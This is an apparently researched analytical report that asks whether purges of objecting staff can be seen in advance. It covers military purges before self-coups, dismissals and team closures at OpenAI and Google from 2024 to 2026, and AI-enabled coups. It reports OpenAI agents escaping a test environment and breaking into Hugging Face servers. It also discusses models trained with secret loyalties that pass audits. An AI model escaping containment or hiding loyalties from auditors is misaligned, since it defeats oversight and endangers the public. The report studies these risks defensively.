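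Because purges are so common, many self-coups will follow one by coincidence. If every dictatorship had a 25% chance of a purge each year, and purges had nothing to do with self-coups, 44% of self-coups would still follow a purge within two years. The real figure would be lower, because some leaders purge repeatedly while others rarely do. Still, a list of self-coups that followed purges is weak evidence of a connection, especially if someone chose the cases because of the purges.

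A sign is useful if it appears much more often before self-coups than at other times. If 100 dictatorships had a total of two self-coups a year, a century would give 10,000 country-years, 200 with a self-coup and 9,800 without. The frequencies in the table are invented, except for the 44%, which comes from the calculation above.

| Sign in the previous two years | Years with a self-coup (200) | Other years (9,800) | Chance of a self-coup when the sign is present |
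|---|---|---|---|
| Any military purge | 160 (80%) | 4,312 (44%) | 3.6% |
| Removal of a commander near the capital | 100 (50%) | 980 (10%) | 9% |
| Removal of the forces' top lawyers | 40 (20%) | 98 (1%) | 29% |

In this hypothetical example, the chance of a self-coup is 2% without any other information. Learning that some kind of purge has happened hardly changes that chance, because purges precede four out of five self-coups but are also common when no self-coup follows. The removal of lawyers precedes only one in five self-coups, but it is far more informative because it rarely happens otherwise.

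### Whether anyone has tested the link

No published study seems to have measured how often self-coups follow purges. Researchers have mostly studied how purges relate to other outcomes. For example, *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (2016) found that purging high-ranking officials helps regimes that have been through a civil war avoid another.

*Purging Militaries* addresses obedience more directly by examining whether purges make government forces more willing to kill civilians. A purge could put more willing commanders in charge, but it could also leave officers resentful and their units badly coordinated. In the data, purges of more than a hundred people were associated with fewer killings, while purges of top officers made no clear difference. This gives little support to the idea that a purge produces an obedient army. But a small purge at the top could be enough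 for a self-coup, which may need only a few units.

Purges may also come before wars. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) examines Xi Jinping's removal of five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission since 2022. A leader who no longer has generals strong enough to remove him can take more risks. But he has also lost experienced commanders, so he would be unwise to start a war soon afterwards. As with promotions for loyalty, the loss of ability should matter less for a self-coup than for a war.

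*Coup-proofing, Military Purges and Authoritarian Power Grab in Hybrid Regimes*, a conference paper, comes closest to a direct test. It argues that when democratizing governments push officers out of politics, they make a coup more likely but also leave a vacuum that an authoritarian leader can fill with loyalists. Its abstract reports support from several datasets and a case study of Turkey between 2002 and 2017, but gives no figures. The paper's term "power grab" may also cover more than self-coups.

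A proper test would also need data on elected governments. *Purging Militaries* recommends collecting this data and cites recent events in Hungary, Turkey and the United States as reasons.

### Purges in measures of personal rule

Some researchers treat purges as one part of personalism, the degree to which a dictator personally controls the main sources of power. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, use an index with eight items. Four of them concern the security forces:

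- The dictator controls the security forces personally.
- He has created an armed force loyal only to him.
- He promotes officers for loyalty, or because they belong to his own ethnic, regional or political group.
- He has had officers from other groups arrested or killed without a proper trial.

The other four items cover his control over high appointments and the ruling party. According to the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, every item is a yes-or-no question except the one on loyalty-based promotion, which has several grades. A statistical model turns the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

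Timoneda and colleagues found that the score rises by an average of 0.06 in a year when a dictator survives a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in other years. After a group of Libyan officers tried to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 1975, he cut the ruling council from twelve members to five, abolished it two years later, and brought men from his own tribe into sensitive army posts. A failed coup therefore gives a ruler both a good defensive reason for a purge and an opportunity to take more power than his defence requires.

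The index has two weaknesses as a source of warnings. Its purge item covers only killings and arrests, so the dismissals of Changarnier and of Brazil's three service chiefs would not count. *Purging Militaries* also points out that once researchers have recorded a purge under a leader, they normally keep the same answer for the rest of his rule. Stalin, for instance, counts as purging the army in every year he was in power, which may describe his regime fairly but would not have helped anyone judge when to worry.

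### Which removals deserve more suspicion

Without a direct test, an observer can at best ask which kinds of removal would be unusual if the ruler only wanted to protect himself or change his policies.

Removals of senior lawyers, police chiefs or election officials fit this description, because fear of a coup hardly explains them. France's president replaced the head of the Paris police 37 days before his self-coup, but Peru's president removed the judges only after his.

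Changes among the commanders near the capital are a more ambiguous sign, because a ruler who fears a coup would make them too. They are stronger evidence of a planned seizure of power if he passes over the usual candidates, as Louis-Napoléon did when he brought Saint-Arnaud from Algeria.

Fixed terms help outsiders because they set a normal date for replacing an officer. A president who dismisses an officer halfway through a term has chosen to depart from that schedule. Keeping a favourite past the normal date can be just as revealing, and Fujimori changed the law so that he could do this.

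A leader who must soon leave office also has more to gain from a self-coup. Louis-Napoléon could not stand for re-election, and Bolsonaro had lost his election. Zhu's list of autocoups cannot show how much the end of a term raises the risk, because it leaves out the many leaders who left when their terms ended. Fujimori and Yoon both launched self-coups with more than two years left in office, so an approaching deadline is not necessary.

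An innocent explanation is more likely in some circumstances. Lula, for example, dismissed his army chief shortly after an attack on Brazil's government. New presidents also ordinarily replace their predecessors' appointees, though Fujimori's first changes, before his self-coup, fitted that pattern too.

### The US dismissals of 2025

On 21 February 2025, a month after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior officer in the US armed forces. That evening he also dismissed the head of the navy, the air force's second-ranking officer, and the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force.

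Trump had the legal authority to do this. Three- and four-star officers serve at the president's pleasure and hold their rank only while they hold the post that goes with it. But the chairman has a fixed term, which Congress designed to overlap presidential elections, and no president had ever fired a chairman. Trump chose Dan Caine, a retired three-star general, to replace Brown. Caine had held none of the posts that qualify an officer to be chairman under the law, but a president can waive that requirement in the national interest. The Senate confirmed him in April.

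Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he removed the lawyers because he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders and thought them poorly suited to giving legal advice. He did not say which lawful orders they might have obstructed. NBC News reported that he had a list of other officers to dismiss, most of whom had been close to his predecessor, worked on diversity programmes or expressed views that Trump's allies disliked.

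Six days after the dismissals, the political scientist Lindsay Cohn described them as coup-proofing in *Trump's Military Purge Spells Trouble for Democracy and Defense* (2025). Cohn argued that Trump was replacing officers for reasons other than competence, and that other officers would learn it was safer to leave or keep quiet than to object. Removing all three lawyers at once suggested to Cohn that the administration meant to do things that independent lawyers might advise against. Cohn thought the dismissals made a military coup less likely but made the forces more likely to obey questionable orders, such as orders to suppress protests.

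This case has two of the more suspicious features, the removal of lawyers and the early end of a fixed term, but others were missing. The chairman advises the president but commands no troops, and Trump had almost four years left in office. The administration had also promised to end diversity programmes, which gave it a policy reason to replace the officers who ran them.

Hegseth's remark about roadblocks may have referred to combat abroad, since he had complained for years that military lawyers made soldiers fight too cautiously. It may equally have referred to the use of troops at home. Either way, the next lawyers in those posts knew why their predecessors had gone, which could make them less willing to call an order unlawful.

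The base rate is an average over all leaders, and it is probably too low for Trump, because he had already tried to stay in office after losing the 2020 election. But the armed forces never backed that attempt, so he had reason to distrust senior officers, whether he wanted to protect himself, take revenge or make a seizure of power easier.

Other officials were dismissed later in 2025, including the head of the National Security Agency in April and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in August. By early December 2026, more than 21 months after Brown's removal, Congress and the courts were still sitting. That interval is slightly longer than the longest lead times in Peru and Brazil. It makes it less likely that Trump dismissed Brown and the lawyers as part of a plan for an early self-coup, but it is weaker evidence about what he might do later. His term ends in January 2029, and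 the constitution bars him from being elected again. If he tried to stay on, the changes he made in 2025 might help him even if he made them for other reasons.

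## AI companies, 2024–2026: dismissals and departures of objecting staff

Researchers and policy staff at AI companies lost or left their jobs in disputes over information security, products, military contracts and the pace of AI development. None of the events below shows anyone at an AI company preparing to seize power. They are useful here only for testing how soon and how clearly outsiders learn that people who objected have gone.

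A government that dismisses a general usually has to name a successor, but a company does not have to announce that an employee has left. Whether outsiders learn why therefore depends largely on how the person left. A company that dismisses someone may prefer to say little. Someone who resigns can explain why, unless a contract prevents it. In a reorganisation, the staff may all keep their jobs but lose the team that gave them influence.

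### Three dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for such a slowdown.

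All three had recently voiced their worries publicly. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) quotes a post of 10 September in which Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. Outsiders could therefore recognize them as objectors as soon as they were dismissed, although Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked their posts to the dismissals.

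Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had also worked on an embarrassing investigation. In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI opened its internal records of the attack to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and to Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also took part. The two organizations had access for six days, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), and METR published a detailed report in late August.

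On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that raised security concerns. The technique reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI soon began looking for a leak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a Free Press Journal article relaying later Wall Street Journal reporting, states that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

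OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers on 1 October, and the Wall Street Journal reported it the same day. The first version of the article named nobody, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) recounts that the Journal later added the names, citing anonymous sources. Several other outlets carried the story that day or the next, relying mostly on the Journal. Users of X had apparently noticed the departures even earlier. OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals" for mishandling sensitive information, but did not say what the information was or who had received it.

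### Two accounts of the dismissals

The researchers gave their side on 8 October, in a letter to three of OpenAI's internal oversight bodies that they also published. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source for the article about Astra, which they say undermined their own work. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals. From the letter and their posts on X, it appears that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

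- **Korbak** said that the company objected to the way he communicated with METR. It told him this verbally and gave no details. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and the letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
- **Balesni** said that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter maintains that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.
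- **Wang** said that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

Balesni said the stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. In a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that the company had punished the researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

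OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that the three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo. In the memo, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

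OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrets, because details of a model's design are valuable to competitors and one of its engineers had been arrested only weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging a room where its executives met. But the public has only the company's word that its policies were clear and that the three broke them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed specific reasons for the dismissals. The company told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told.

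The researchers' account is also incomplete. Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, but he and the company may disagree about which details were sensitive. Both sides could even be describing the same conduct. The three may have kept talking to outsiders as they always had, while OpenAI, alarmed by the article about Astra, may have begun to treat this as a breach. Korbak and colleagues similarly write that conduct considered normal a month earlier might now be grounds for dismissal.

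One test for a pretext is whether the company tolerated the same behaviour in people who did not object, much as historians compare Hitler's treatment of Fritsch with his treatment of Funk. Outsiders could apply this test only if they knew how OpenAI handled other breaches, and companies rarely publish such records.

### What came out later

About three weeks after the dismissals, the public learned that the outside contact was Ryan Greenblatt. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in the researchers' Signal chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. The company suspected the researchers of passing him details of its model designs, but they say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

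This finding may have an innocent explanation. Redwood was one of two organizations that OpenAI had invited to examine the Hugging Face attack, so some contact was to be expected. People use disappearing messages out of ordinary caution as well as to hide leaks. Because the messages were deleted, they can't be used to determine which side is right.

A court may never settle the dispute. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said in comments quoted by Nolan that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or complain inside their company. It does not protect those who share information with private organizations or the press, and Bullock thought it probably should not. If he is right about the law, the three would find it hard to bring a whistleblower case even if their account is true, and without a lawsuit OpenAI has less reason to hand over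 its evidence.

When news of the dismissals broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent the company 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. An answer to that would give outsiders something close to the comparison they need, but the Democrats were then in the minority in the House and could not compel the company to respond.

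The lawmakers' letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention this when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. So staff objected and were overruled, and outsiders learned of it only after the attack.

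METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Its president described the Hugging Face attack to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026), and OpenAI dismissed METR's former contact the next day. The testimony cannot have started the inquiry, although the timing looks suspicious, because OpenAI had begun checking phones before it.

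The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR among the company's embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to end all outside scrutiny. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised such access on 12 September, and the row over the dismissals had made it more awkward to leave METR out.

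### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. On 11 April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety.

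Aschenbrenner did not give his version in detail until an interview in early June, nearly eight weeks later. He said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He believed the real trouble had begun with a memo warning that the company was not protecting its secrets well enough against foreign spies, especially Chinese ones. After a security incident he sent the memo to the board, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. According to the summary of the interview in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, before dismissing him the company questioned him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's "loyalty" to the company.

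If Leopold Aschenbrenner remembers the questioning correctly, OpenAI asked about his loyalty as well as about a document. But an employer investigating a leak might well ask about loyalty, and his is the only detailed account. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Much less is public about Izmailov, even though the same news story named both men.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team and had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. The public learned of the dismissal 10 to 40 days later, when The Wall Street Journal reported it on 10 February. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation false. Such an allegation is particularly hard for outsiders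 to assess, because the evidence is usually in personnel files that the company has a legitimate reason to keep confidential.

### Resignations and the agreements that kept them quiet

Employees who resign can usually say why right away. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, announced that he was leaving the company, and within days he wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". More recently, an Anthropic researcher resigned partly because of the Hugging Face attack and gave dire warnings about where AI was heading, which lawmakers soon noticed.

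For some time, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Some of the agreements also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. An outsider might therefore know that a researcher had left without giving a reason, but not that the researcher had agreed to stay silent to keep their shares.

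Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman apologized the next day, saying he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published corporate documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. The arrangement had existed for at least 13 months before the public learned of it. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that, after some pushback, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

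On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks after other channels have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, gave OpenAI credit for changing its policy but said employees might still fear being fired and sued. About half of the signers withheld their names.

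Staff can also leave one at a time without outsiders noticing how many have gone. Outsiders learned the number of departures at OpenAI from one former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that he estimated the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He said he could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that many shared his fear that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

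### Google and military contracts

Objectors at Google have been easier to identify because many campaigned openly before they left. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The technology site Gizmodo reported on 14 May that about a dozen employees had resigned over the project and explained their reasons in a document that circulated inside the company. Their exact leaving dates are not all public, so the delay is unclear. On 1 June a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

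In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. The employees who resigned in 2018 had helped persuade Google to make the promise, and they no longer worked there to object when it was dropped.

On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over another contract, Project Nimbus, which provided cloud services to the Israeli government. Protesters objected that the Israeli military could benefit, while Google said the work was not aimed at military uses. The day after the sit-ins, the company dismissed 28 people for disrupting work, and it later dismissed about 20 more. The public knew almost immediately because the protesters had broadcast the sit-ins.

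The campaign's organizers said some of the people Google dismissed had only been standing nearby, which the company denied. Workers took the dispute to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints. In this case the reason for the dismissals was fairly clear from the start, and the argument was mostly about whether Google was entitled to dismiss people for it.

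### Teams that disappeared

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it and just after both of its leaders had left. The company had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune (2024) lists the failure to deliver this among the problems that came to light in May 2024. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

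In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, announced in one post that he was resigning and that the AGI Readiness team was closing. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up its Mission Alignment team, which had about seven members. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader its chief futurist.

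In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by hacking. Responsibility for each kind of risk reportedly passed to senior staff in other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the third safety team the company has disbanded, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

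OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team and says it made a single leadership change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*. Yet OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, presents the closure as fact. Anyone who counted closures from that database would include one that the company denies.

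A reorganisation may have nothing to do with objections. Companies often reshuffle teams, and OpenAI was also cutting costs before a planned share sale. There are also good arguments for putting safety specialists in product teams, where they may hear about problems earlier. But a team leader who could once report that a model was too dangerous may become one of several specialists who each see only part of the problem. Rulers who bypassed a doubtful general similarly reduced his influence without dismissing him.

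### How long the public had to wait

| Event | Kind of change | Delay before the public knew | Who disclosed it | Company's explanation | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Resignations | Unclear | Gizmodo | None needed, since staff chose to leave | Google let the contract expire |
| OpenAI, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024 | Dismissals | Unclear | The Information | Leaking information | Aschenbrenner disputes it |
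| Google, Project Nimbus, April 2024 | Dismissals | Less than a day | Google and the protesters | Disrupting work | Workers filed a labour complaint |
| OpenAI, non-disparagement terms | Condition of leaving | At least 13 months | Vox | Altman said he had not known | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Reorganisation | A few days at most | The press | Spreading the work across research | Team closed |
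| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Reorganisation | None known | Brundage | Moving staff to other teams | Team closed |
| OpenAI, Beiermeister, January 2026 | Dismissal | 10 to 40 days | The Wall Street Journal | Sex discrimination | Beiermeister denies it |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, early 2026 | Reorganisation | Probably weeks | Platformer | Routine reorganisation | Team closed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, July 2026 | Reorganisation | About two weeks | Financial Times | A single change of leadership | OpenAI denies closing the team |
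| OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Dismissals | Less than a day | The Wall Street Journal | Mishandling sensitive information | Both sides stand by their accounts |

Outsiders usually learned within weeks, and sometimes within hours, that people had left or a team had changed, mostly from journalists and former employees. The reasons took longer to emerge, and OpenAI and the employees it dismissed still contradict each other about them.

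These delays probably make companies look more transparent than they are, because the table includes only events that somebody eventually disclosed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had posted their worries under their own names, and reporters were already following the Hugging Face affair. About half of the signatories of the June 2024 open letter were anonymous. If their employers have since dismissed any of them, nobody outside would know that an objector had gone.

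## Whether a purge of objecting AI staff would be visible in advance

A purge at an AI company could help someone take over a country if AI systems did the work of the soldiers and officials whom a self-coup needs. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. Even dictators depend on people who might refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that outperformed soldiers, civil servants and other workers would let a ruler do without those people.

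Their main worry about such systems is singular loyalty, an AI system's obedience to one person or a small group above the law or the institution it serves. A leader has to earn an officer's loyalty and can lose it, but engineers could train loyalty into a machine. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country under threat buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state wants the robots to obey him as commander-in-chief, and the engineers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. In some situations the robots will then carry out his illegal orders.

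A plotter might not need to control every system. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Coups by human soldiers can succeed in a similar way, because officers who don't know what the others think tend to wait.

AI systems could also refuse more reliably than people. If developers trained a model to reject illegal orders, every copy would reject them, regardless of threats of prison or offers of promotion. Forethought recommends such training and does not expect singular loyalty to arise by default. But it is hard to specify when a system should refuse, since the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. Generals also may not trust a machine to overrule them.

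A president who wants an obedient human army has to win over, replace or bypass its commanders one by one. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so a single change could affect them all. The people who could refuse are then those who train the model, test it and approve its release.

### How much of the work AI already does

Forethought said in April 2025 that these dangers required AI much more capable than any that existed then. AI companies have since moved closer to that. The evaluator METR had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It was quite uncertain about both figures,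 and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

A team can work twice as fast with AI and still consist of people who can object, but that could change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. Todd thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. But a company could keep people in charge of approvals even after it no longer needed them for research.

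Armed forces seem further from having AI staff that could object to illegal orders. Forethought notes that developers designed the military AI of 2025 only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. A president who wants to close a parliament still needs people to do it, though AI might help him plan the operation or write the propaganda.

AI staff could therefore lose their power to object well before soldiers do. In Peru and Brazil, the longest lead times were about 20 months. At an AI company, several generations of models might pass between the removal of objectors and any attempt to take advantage of it. Outsiders would have more time to react but would find it harder to connect the two events.

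### Departures, reasons and consequences

To recognize a purge, an outsider needs to know that someone has left, why, and what they could have blocked by staying. All of this is usually easier to find out about senior officers than about AI staff.

| What an outsider needs to know | Senior officers | AI company staff |
|---|---|---|
| That someone has left | Governments publish top posts and usually name a successor | Companies rarely announce departures below the top |
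| Whether the timing is unusual | Fixed terms and retirement ages often set a normal date | There is usually no normal date |
| Why they left | Ministers usually give a reason, and legislators can question them | Confidentiality terms and personnel files hide much of it |
| What they could have blocked | The post shows which troops or legal advice it controlled | Job titles seldom show who can change a model or stop a change |

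When President Trump dismissed General Brown partway through a fixed term, everyone could see that the dismissal came early. American AI companies mostly employ people at will, so either side can end the job at any time, usually without giving a reason. Because a safety researcher employed this way has no fixed term, outsiders cannot tell from the date of a departure whether it was early.

Legislators can sometimes ask about a change of commanders before it takes effect, but nobody holds a hearing when a company appoints a new head of model safety. The US Senate has to confirm the most senior officers, and South Korean lawmakers made Kim Yong-hyun answer questions about martial law in public at his confirmation hearing.

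The stated reasons for removing officers are often false, as when Hitler's government said Fritsch had left because of his health. A layoff can hide the real reason better than a lie can. If a company dismisses fifty people to save money, and five of them were objectors, the stated reason is true of the other 45. The five may suspect that a manager chose them for their views, but they would struggle to prove it. A reorganisation can have a similar effect without anyone losing their job. Even when a company dismisses only a few people, as OpenAI did in October 2026, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the stated reason is a pretext.

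Outsiders would find it hardest to learn what a departure makes possible. In 1851 politicians in Paris knew which troops Changarnier commanded, so they knew what the president had gained by dismissing him. Many AI researchers have a title such as "member of technical staff", and outsiders can't tell from it whether they can stop a training run. Journalists may report a famous researcher's resignation and miss that of an unknown engineer who controlled access to the training data.

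### Forty people and five removals

Suppose forty people at an AI company can each block a change to its main model. Only five of them would do so if the chief executive tried to make the model obey him alone, and he decides to remove those five. In an ordinary year, 15% of the group leave, and the company replaces them.

About three people would normally leave in six months, so the five removals bring the total to eight. If people leave independently, the number of departures roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* departures is *λ*^*k* × *e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!, where *λ* is the expected number. With *λ* = 3, the chance of eight or more is about 1%, so an outsider with these figures would have good reason to ask questions.

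If the chief executive spreads the same five removals over eighteen months, they are harder to notice. On average, nine people would leave in that time anyway, so the removals would bring the total to 14. There is about a 7% chance that 14 or more people would leave without any purge.

| What the outsider counts | Expected | Counted | Chance of at least this many without a purge |
|---|---|---|---|
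| All departures in six months | 3 | 8 | About 1% |
| All departures in eighteen months | 9 | 14 | About 7% |
| Half of the departures in six months | 1.5 | 4 | About 7% |
| Departures among ten known objectors in six months | 0.75 | 5 | About 0.1% |

Hearing of only half the departures weakens an outsider's evidence about as much as having to watch for eighteen months. But if ten of the forty had already objected in public, and all five people removed were among those ten, the pattern would be very hard to explain by chance. However, unhappy people are more likely to resign. If 40% of known objectors normally left each year, two would be expected to leave in six months, and the chance of five or more leaving would rise to about 5%.

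These percentages probably understate how often coincidences happen. People often leave together, such as when a popular manager goes or a rival starts recruiting. Someone who watched fifty groups of staff for two years would also examine 200 six-month periods, and could expect about two false alarms at the 1% level. As with military purges, most of the clusters an observer notices may have ordinary causes.

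### Getting past the staff without removing them

A careful chief executive might withhold access instead of dismissing anyone. Forethought expects companies to restrict their most dangerous systems to fewer employees, and there are good reasons to do this, such as protection against spies. But employees who can't examine a model can't easily tell what somebody has done to it. The chief executive may be able to exempt himself, for example by saying that monitoring makes him less productive. The forty would keep their jobs and titles, like a general whom a ruler has bypassed.

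He could also stop replacing people who leave. If 15% left each year, forty people would become 29 after two years and 21 after four. Journalists would have no dismissals to report, and the company could say it was saving money. If he did replace them, he could choose people less likely to object.

Automation could remove the remaining objectors' influence. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to observe further ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system might then follow a legal but unethical instruction to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, so that they appear to serve their institution while working for someone else. Outsiders would probably never hear that the engineers had objected,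 because the dispute was an internal argument about product design.

A few people could also change what a model refuses without telling the rest of the staff. In 2025, Forethought judged that secretly putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult because of the technical work involved. This protection weakens as AI does more of that work. Auditors might find such a change if they could examine the model and its training data, but a secretly loyal model could behave well in their tests.

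These methods have their own risks for the chief executive. Researchers will complain if they lose access to a model they need. Attrition takes years, and he can't be sure that the objectors will be the ones who leave. He still has to trust whoever helps him make a secret change, at least until AI can do all the work.

### Why outsiders might still notice

Reporters follow the leading AI companies closely, and the Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals on the day they happened. AI staff can also say what they think under their own names, while armies often restrict what officers may say about politics. Outsiders may therefore know who the objectors are before they leave. In the example above, knowing this made five removals much easier to recognize.

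AI researchers also have less to fear from refusing, because a dismissed researcher may soon find work at a rival company, while an officer who refuses an order can hardly join another country's army. The hypothetical officer who stood to lose three times as much by refusing as by obeying had to be more than 75% sure that the attempt would fail before refusing. A researcher whose job offer makes the two losses equal only has to be more than 50% sure.

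But a healthy job market also gives every departure an innocent explanation. A researcher who joins a rival may have wanted more money, and any criticism he makes of his old company will look self-interested.

Outsiders learn from a public resignation who left and why. But it can also help the leader, because an objector who resigns in protest can no longer block anything. Beck's resignation in 1938 had this drawback, and the German public did not even hear of it for more than two months.

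The law requires few relevant disclosures. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must report within four business days when a director or one of their most senior executives leaves, but the rule doesn't cover safety researchers. Large American employers must normally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which usually means at least 50 people at one site. The chief executive in the example could dismiss all 40 people without reaching that number.

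### What embedded assessors can report

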